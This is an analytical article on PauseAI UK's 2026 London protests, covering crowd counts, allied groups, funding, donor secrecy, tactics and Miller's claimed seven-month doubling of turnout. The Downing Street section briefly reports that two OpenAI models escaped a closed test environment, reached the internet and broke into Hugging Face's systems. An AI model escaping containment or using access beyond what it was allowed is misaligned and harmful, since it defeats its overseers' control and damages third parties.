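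On Saturday 28 February 2026, protesters on the March Against the Machines walked from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross, past the offices of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. PauseAI UK organised the march with Pull the Plug, a campaign group founded a few months earlier, and Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies.

Pull the Plug started at the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*. Its founders were Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who had helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion. The group campaigns against the harm AI does now and wants citizens' assemblies with legally binding powers to decide how AI develops. PauseAI worries mainly about systems that companies have yet to build. Campaigners on the two sides have historically been at odds, but Lurken told Transformer that there were "good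 points on both sides" and that the movement did not have to choose between them.

Maxime Fournes, chief executive of PauseAI Global, told the crowd outside DeepMind that groups with very different concerns had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". But many marchers objected to the AI that already exists. Three picture-book authors and illustrators had brought a flag reading "AI is the thief of everything". Others talked about the water that data centres use, and a musician suggested licensing AI for legitimate purposes only. A pause would do little for these people, because PauseAI would leave today's systems in use. PauseAI also could not be sure that a citizens' assembly would vote for a pause.

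The organisers did not try to settle these differences. After the march they held an assembly where people discussed their fears in small groups and were free to disagree. The march also seems to have attracted people who do not normally follow AI policy. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had dominated that week's AI news, but the protesters Transformer's reporter asked had not been following it.

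Transformer put the crowd at about 300 at its peak, and PauseAI (2026) claimed "more than 300" in its press release. Pull the Plug estimated 500 for the whole day, including the assembly. The peak and whole-day figures could both be right, since people came and went. PauseAI UK's organiser has admitted that the figure of 300 is very uncertain, because nobody could see the whole march at once. On any of these figures, the protest was several times the size of the one outside DeepMind the summer before.

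### A pause in principle

PauseAI demanded that day that the chief executive of every AI company publicly support a "pause in principle". On its page for the march, the group explained that this meant supporting a pause if everyone else stopped at the same time and independent auditors monitored every company and country. It had made a similar request of companies at Bletchley Park in 2023.

The demand is meant to get around the problem of the race. A company that promises to stop if all the others do gives up nothing until they agree. If the leading companies all made the promise, governments would have less reason to fear that the industry would fight a treaty. But a chief executive could make the promise, expect that its conditions would never be met, and carry on as before.

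PauseAI wrote before the march that Hassabis had already told the reporter Emily Chang he would support such a pause, "just two years" after the group first asked for one. It counted this as a win, with "two to go": Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The march cannot have persuaded Hassabis, because he spoke before it took place. PauseAI's earlier protests might have influenced him, but the order of events is the only evidence for that.

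In July, Amodei was among more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies who signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan, also signed it. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing AI down, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

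So Amodei had asked for the means to carry out a slowdown without promising to support one. That is still useful to PauseAI, since its auditors would need such tools to do their job. But Nolan does not mention the protesters, and attributes the statement mainly to unease about AI systems that help to build their own successors and alarm over a recent hacking incident.

### Downing Street, September 2026

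OpenAI had disclosed the hacking incident earlier in July. During a cybersecurity test, two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from a closed environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In early September, warnings from AI researchers that the technology could wipe out humanity made headlines. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's campaign within days, according to Foot, who does not explain what signing up involved. Miller told Foot that everything had changed "suddenly last week". The warnings seem to have contributed more to the surge than the break-in, which was weeks old by then.

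The headlines cited a 10% chance of extinction. IBTimes UK's *10% Chance of Extinction* (2026) attributes the figure to Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who said he personally believed there was a greater than 10% chance that AI could "kill all humans" within the next decade. Miller said it was Jacob Coxon who had told the world that AI researchers earnestly believe AI could kill everyone by the end of this decade, but did not credit him with the 10% figure. The two accounts are compatible, because Hubinger was giving his own estimate while Coxon, as Miller described it, was reporting what researchers think. Foot's article combines the 10% figure with the 2030 deadline, but in IBTimes UK's version Hubinger's estimate runs to about 2036.

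PauseAI UK protested at the gates of Downing Street on Tuesday 15 September. IBTimes UK says it was on the Wednesday, but Foot's date is more likely to be right because Foot interviewed Miller there. Neither report gives a head count. Miller said that without a pause, 10% was "somewhat optimistic". He did not expect extinction, because he thought people would realise the danger and stop.

Some sceptics suspected that the warnings were marketing, because saying a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. Others saw political brinkmanship between the United States and China. Miller said it was "totally understandable" to suspect a "bizarre marketing stunt", but pointed out that many of the world's top scientists agree about the risk. This is a reasonable reply, because university researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell have long given similar warnings. But it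 doesn't show that Hubinger's 10% estimate is right, since that is a personal judgement and other experts disagree with it.

On the same day, Louise Haigh, deputy to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the annual congress of Britain's trade unions in Brighton that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of those developing the technology. She said it was "ready to work with international partners" and that there were "huge risks" without the right guard-rails. This was more urgent than anything Narayan had said in December, but Haigh did not offer a pause or, in the remarks that Foot quotes, a bill. She may not have been answering the protesters. Three days before the protest, IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that more than 70 parliamentarians had been pressing Burnham to back international safeguards on superintelligence.

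### Two marches from the BBC

PauseAI held its next big march on Saturday 21 November. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, a report by the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, describes hundreds of people gathering outside the BBC and walking to the entrance of Downing Street. Their placards included messages that AI was the stupidest way to die and that it was not too late to regulate. Speakers urged the government to prepare stricter rules. The report adds that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, had called for an AI law and an independent regulator.

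Mills (2026) gives a higher figure in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, a short article on a specialist news site two weeks later. Mills writes that around 1,000 people joined what PauseAI described as its largest rally to date, demanding a formal moratorium on advanced AI. "Hundreds" and "around 1,000" are not far apart, and neither report explains how anyone counted. It is safest to say that several hundred people came, and possibly about 1,000. That is probably more than in February, when PauseAI shared the recruiting with Pull the Plug.

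Pull the Plug marched along the same route on 5 December, this time with Extinction Rebellion. The organisers reused the name March Against the Machines from the joint march in February, so the two events are easy to confuse. Mills reports that hundreds of people followed giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg to Downing Street and called for state controls on AI and data centre growth. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage among its reasons to come, but not extinction. It invites people to join blocs for climate campaigners, trade unionists, students and others.

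Neither account names PauseAI as an organiser, and Mills treats PauseAI's November march as a separate event. Some of the group's supporters may have joined in on 5 December, but there is no evidence that the group itself took part.

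## How the group is run and funded, and the dispute over its tactics

A very small organisation ran PauseAI UK's protests. In spring 2026 Joseph Miller counted about 20 volunteers who did more than three hours of behind-the-scenes work a month, and perhaps 100 people who would fairly reliably turn up when asked. At three hours each, the 20 volunteers would contribute 60 hours a month, less than half a full-time job, though some will have given much more. The chapter's staff and activities cost around £100,000 a year.

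### From two protesters to a national chapter

In December 2023, seven months after Alistair Stewart's first protest, the campaigners set up the company PauseAI UK Ltd, and PauseAI listed William Baird as the company's director. The chapter still operated as a division of PauseAI Global, and Miller largely ran it by himself until about mid-2025.

Miller, a former software engineer, is studying for a PhD in AI safety at Oxford. He volunteered for two and a half years before PauseAI began paying him. Matilda da Rui, who had worked in AI alignment and as an entrepreneur, has since joined him as deputy director. The two lead a monthly online meeting, open to anyone, where they explain their plans and local groups share their news.

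The chapter starts a local group when a city has enough keen volunteers. The groups give a standard talk about AI risk to different audiences, lobby local politicians, advertise protests, and help people travel to them. In Bristol, PauseAI West of England planned a two-hour evening launch at a community centre, followed by drinks at the pub. The event page listed 16 people as going.

PauseAI Global (2026) distinguished local groups from chapters in a charter dated 26 March. A local group is an informal gathering, which may represent a city within a national chapter and needs approval to use PauseAI's resources. A chapter must show that it can sustain campaigns and a core team. National groups also take charge of strategy, lobbying and the press in their country.

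By these definitions, PauseAI UK is a chapter and PauseAI London would be one of its local groups. The two are still hard to tell apart in practice, because the chapter organises the big London protests itself and there is no sign that London has its own leadership or budget. The main change is that PauseAI UK now has groups outside London.

### Raising its own money

Until 2026 PauseAI Global paid all the chapter's costs. It had run on less than $600,000 in total since 2023, while expanding to more than 15 countries. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), PauseAI Global's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter. Some of the institute's money has therefore probably helped pay for protests in London.

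PauseAI then became a federation of national chapters, which are separate legal bodies and raise their own funds. They share a mission, a message and a code of conduct, and use the PauseAI name under a licence that PauseAI Global can withdraw. Miller announced that PauseAI Global could support the British chapter only until the end of June 2026, and that it had no money for the months after. As the deadline approached, individuals had given about £5,000.

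In an undated appeal that seems to be from slightly later, PauseAI UK reported raising around £13,000 in two months. That rate, £78,000 a year, was about a fifth less than the chapter was spending. It had enough money left for about three months at its lowest level of spending. PauseAI Global could not easily have helped, since its own leaders wrote in June that their money would run out in October.

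The chapter kept going, but it is unclear how much it has raised since the summer. Miller has written that much of the money available to it comes on condition that the donors are not publicly named.

He acknowledged that this invites suspicion. An investor might secretly pay the group to target a competitor, for example, or an AI company might want regulation that shuts out its rivals. Under his rules, the group checks the identity of anyone who gives more than £1,000. Donors of more than £10,000 must also say where the money came from, whether they are acting for someone else and whether they have major financial interests in AI. The board then decides whether to accept the gift.

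These checks should catch some bad donors, but outsiders still cannot judge the donors for themselves. The four board members at the time were Miller, PauseAI founder Joep Meindertsma, author David Wood and alignment researcher Jonathan Bostock, all long-standing PauseAI members. The policy is also awkward for a group that had campaigned for Google to name its outside testers. Miller said he would prefer to publish every donation, and found it "a bit embarrassing" that some donors would not support a pause openly. He decided to take the money because he thought the group urgently needed to grow.

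### One demand, and a plan for a crisis

PauseAI UK still follows the approach Stewart chose in 2023, holding lawful protests and using a more measured tone than most campaign groups. Many of its members had never campaigned before. The group thinks this makes its protests more interesting to journalists and more attractive to people who usually avoid politics. It backs no party and rules out violence.

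The tone is not always measured. A photograph in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* (2026), credited partly to PauseAI UK, shows protesters with a spinning "Wheel of P(doom)" that has a segment labelled "Everyone Dies". "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.

Da Rui and Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, say the movement makes a single demand, a pause, because people cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". They see a pause as a way to prevent catastrophe and would back a better method if one appeared. PauseAI UK adds that the demand is harder to water down because it is in the group's name. The group also campaigns for smaller measures, such as the liability law, but leaves the detailed drafting of a treaty to other organisations.

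The group sees its main job as turning public worry about AI into pressure on politicians. It expects advances in AI to create that worry, with each one alarming people whom earlier ones had left unmoved. In one scenario, it has 10,000 dedicated volunteers, including 20 in every constituency, who write to their MP and ask for meetings. (Twenty in each of the 650 constituencies would require 13,000.) In the other, an AI disaster frightens millions of people, a million of them march in Westminster, and the prime minister has to open negotiations on a pause.

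Some evidence suggests that politicians want this kind of support. At a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told the organisers that she agreed with them but needed more public backing, though such a reply is also a polite way of declining to act.

The plan had a small trial in September 2026. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and gave his warning, Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer who had put her astrophysics studies in Leicester on hold, helped to organise an emergency protest, according to Huck. If the sign-ups Foot reported came to at least 20,000, even the crowd of around 1,000 that Mills reported in November was at most about a twentieth of that number. Signing up may have taken only a few seconds, and some of those people may live far from London, but the group was a long way from getting most of them to march.

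### Persuasion or disruption

PauseAI's refusal to break the law led to a split in the United States. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had both been involved in PauseAI and wanted to use civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, told Goldman. Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (2025) reports that police arrested three Stop AI protesters in February 2025 for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. PauseAI US is independent of the other chapters, but PauseAI UK shares its name and commitment to non-violence.

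Research on earlier protests does not settle the dispute over disruption. *Go Mobilize Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI*, a study of the campaign against genetically modified crops, found that experts endorse strategic disruption, but that the wider literature is mixed and confrontation can alienate people. It advised against sabotaging chip production and suggested that protesters consider disrupting high-profile AI events. It also concluded that the public is mobilised by a sense of injustice rather than by reasoned arguments about risk, which is a problem for PauseAI UK because its case is largely an argument of that kind.

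Other critics think PauseAI's message is dangerous even when its methods are peaceful. In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The 20-year-old accused of it had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and said that he had never been a member and that none of his messages explicitly called for violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long followed these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise "young, anxious followers" even if nobody tells them to be violent.

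Elmore replied that PauseAI vets its volunteers and has always prohibited violence. Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology. Both points are fair, but neither fully answers Weiss-Blatt's concern about what frightened people might do outside the group's control. Rehman, who told Huck that AI could bring extinction within two years, said she cries about it a few times a week. She has responded by handing out leaflets and giving talks. PauseAI's supporters would say her example shows why frightened people need a peaceful movement to join.

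Some people who share the group's fears about AI doubt that street protest is the way to address them. In an online debate with a PauseAI campaigner, one of them argued that activism works best against plain political oppression, and that thoughtful insiders have done more on complex questions such as nuclear strategy. He said environmentalists had harmed their own cause by opposing nuclear power. The campaigner called this probably the best argument against PauseAI, but he thought doing nothing was riskier, and that a pause was too simple a demand for a movement to distort easily. Miller made a similar point to Foot in September, saying a pause is "easier than climate change" because people do not have to stop using energy.

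Another critic worried that small protests would make it look as if only a "crazy fringe" was concerned about extinction. A supporter replied that every big protest movement starts with small protests, which is true but doesn't show that those early protests did no damage to the cause.

PauseAI UK's work with campaigners who focus on AI's present harms has caused unease too. Miller found that most people in AI safety like broad coalitions in theory but have misgivings when they have to work with groups that do not emphasise extinction. He therefore kept PauseAI UK's sign-up page and demands for the February 2026 march separate from those of Pull the Plug.

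The government objects to the pause itself. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said it would leave AI "to be exploited by other nations to their advantage and our disadvantage". PauseAI replied in *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* that it wants an international agreement, not a halt in Britain alone. That is its current policy, but in June 2023 its protesters asked Rishi Sunak for a national pause, so Kendall's objection had some basis.

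### Do the protests double every seven months?

In his spring 2026 appeal for funds, Miller wrote that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests had doubled "approximately every 7 months". A commenter who thought highly of Miller and wanted donors to keep funding the chapter doubted this, because turnout had been flat between November 2023 and May 2024 and low in February 2025. The jump to 300 in February 2026 came from a march that Pull the Plug had helped bring people to. Counting only half of that crowd as PauseAI's, the commenter estimated turnout at the four protests as roughly 20, 20, 40 and 150.

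Miller accepted that these objections were "basically valid" and that nobody should take seven months seriously as a specific number, but he maintained that the protests were growing at an accelerating rate. He thought 150 was a little low for February 2026, because many marchers had come for both groups. He said the February 2025 protest was small because he had been busy and put far less work into it.

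That explanation weakens the larger claim, because if turnout depends on the organisers' effort, it will not automatically rise as AI improves. Even so, Miller told Foot in September that the group had grown along "an exponential curve mimicking the curve of AI".

The November 2026 march provides a check on the seven-month doubling time. It took place 8.7 months after the February march, so at that rate attendance would have grown from 300 to about 710. Dividing 8.7 by the number of doublings between the two marches gives the actual doubling time in months, but the result depends heavily on whose attendance count one uses. The figure of 500 below only illustrates what "hundreds" might mean.

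| February 2026 | November 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (whole march) | 1,000 | about 5 months |
| 150 (PauseAI's share) | 1,000 | about 3 months |
| 150 (PauseAI's share) | 500 | about 5 months |
| 300 (whole march) | 500 | about 12 months |

Measuring over a longer period gives a steadier estimate. Turnout rose from about 20 in May 2024 to between 500 and 1,000 in November 2026, doubling every five and a half to six and a half months on average. Miller's figure is therefore roughly right for the past two and a half years, though it may slightly understate the growth. But almost all the growth came after February 2025, and the latest increase followed an exceptional burst of publicity, so it would be unwise to use the average to predict turnout at the next march.

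The commenter also estimated a 0.5% chance that the million-person march would happen and succeed. If attendance kept doubling every seven months, about 10,000 people would come by early 2029, so reaching a million would take a disaster that increased the crowd another hundredfold. The commenter multiplied a 50% chance that the doubling would continue, a 10% chance that a big enough warning would come, and a 10% chance that the government would act on the protest.

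Miller replied that the last two factors are not independent. A disaster that brought a million people onto the streets would also frighten ministers, so he thought the chance of government action after such a warning was "fairly high". He put the chance of the warning at about 0.3. He did not give a number for government action, but if it were 0.5, the total would be 7.5%, fifteen times the commenter's estimate. If it stayed at 0.1, the total would be 1.5%.

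All these inputs are guesses, and multiplying them does not give the chance that PauseAI UK brings about a pause. As the commenter pointed out, that also depends on whether such a march would have happened without the group and whether Britain could lead other countries to a treaty. As evidence of the group's own contribution, Miller said that London has consistently had larger AI protests than any other city, though he admitted there are "a million confounders".
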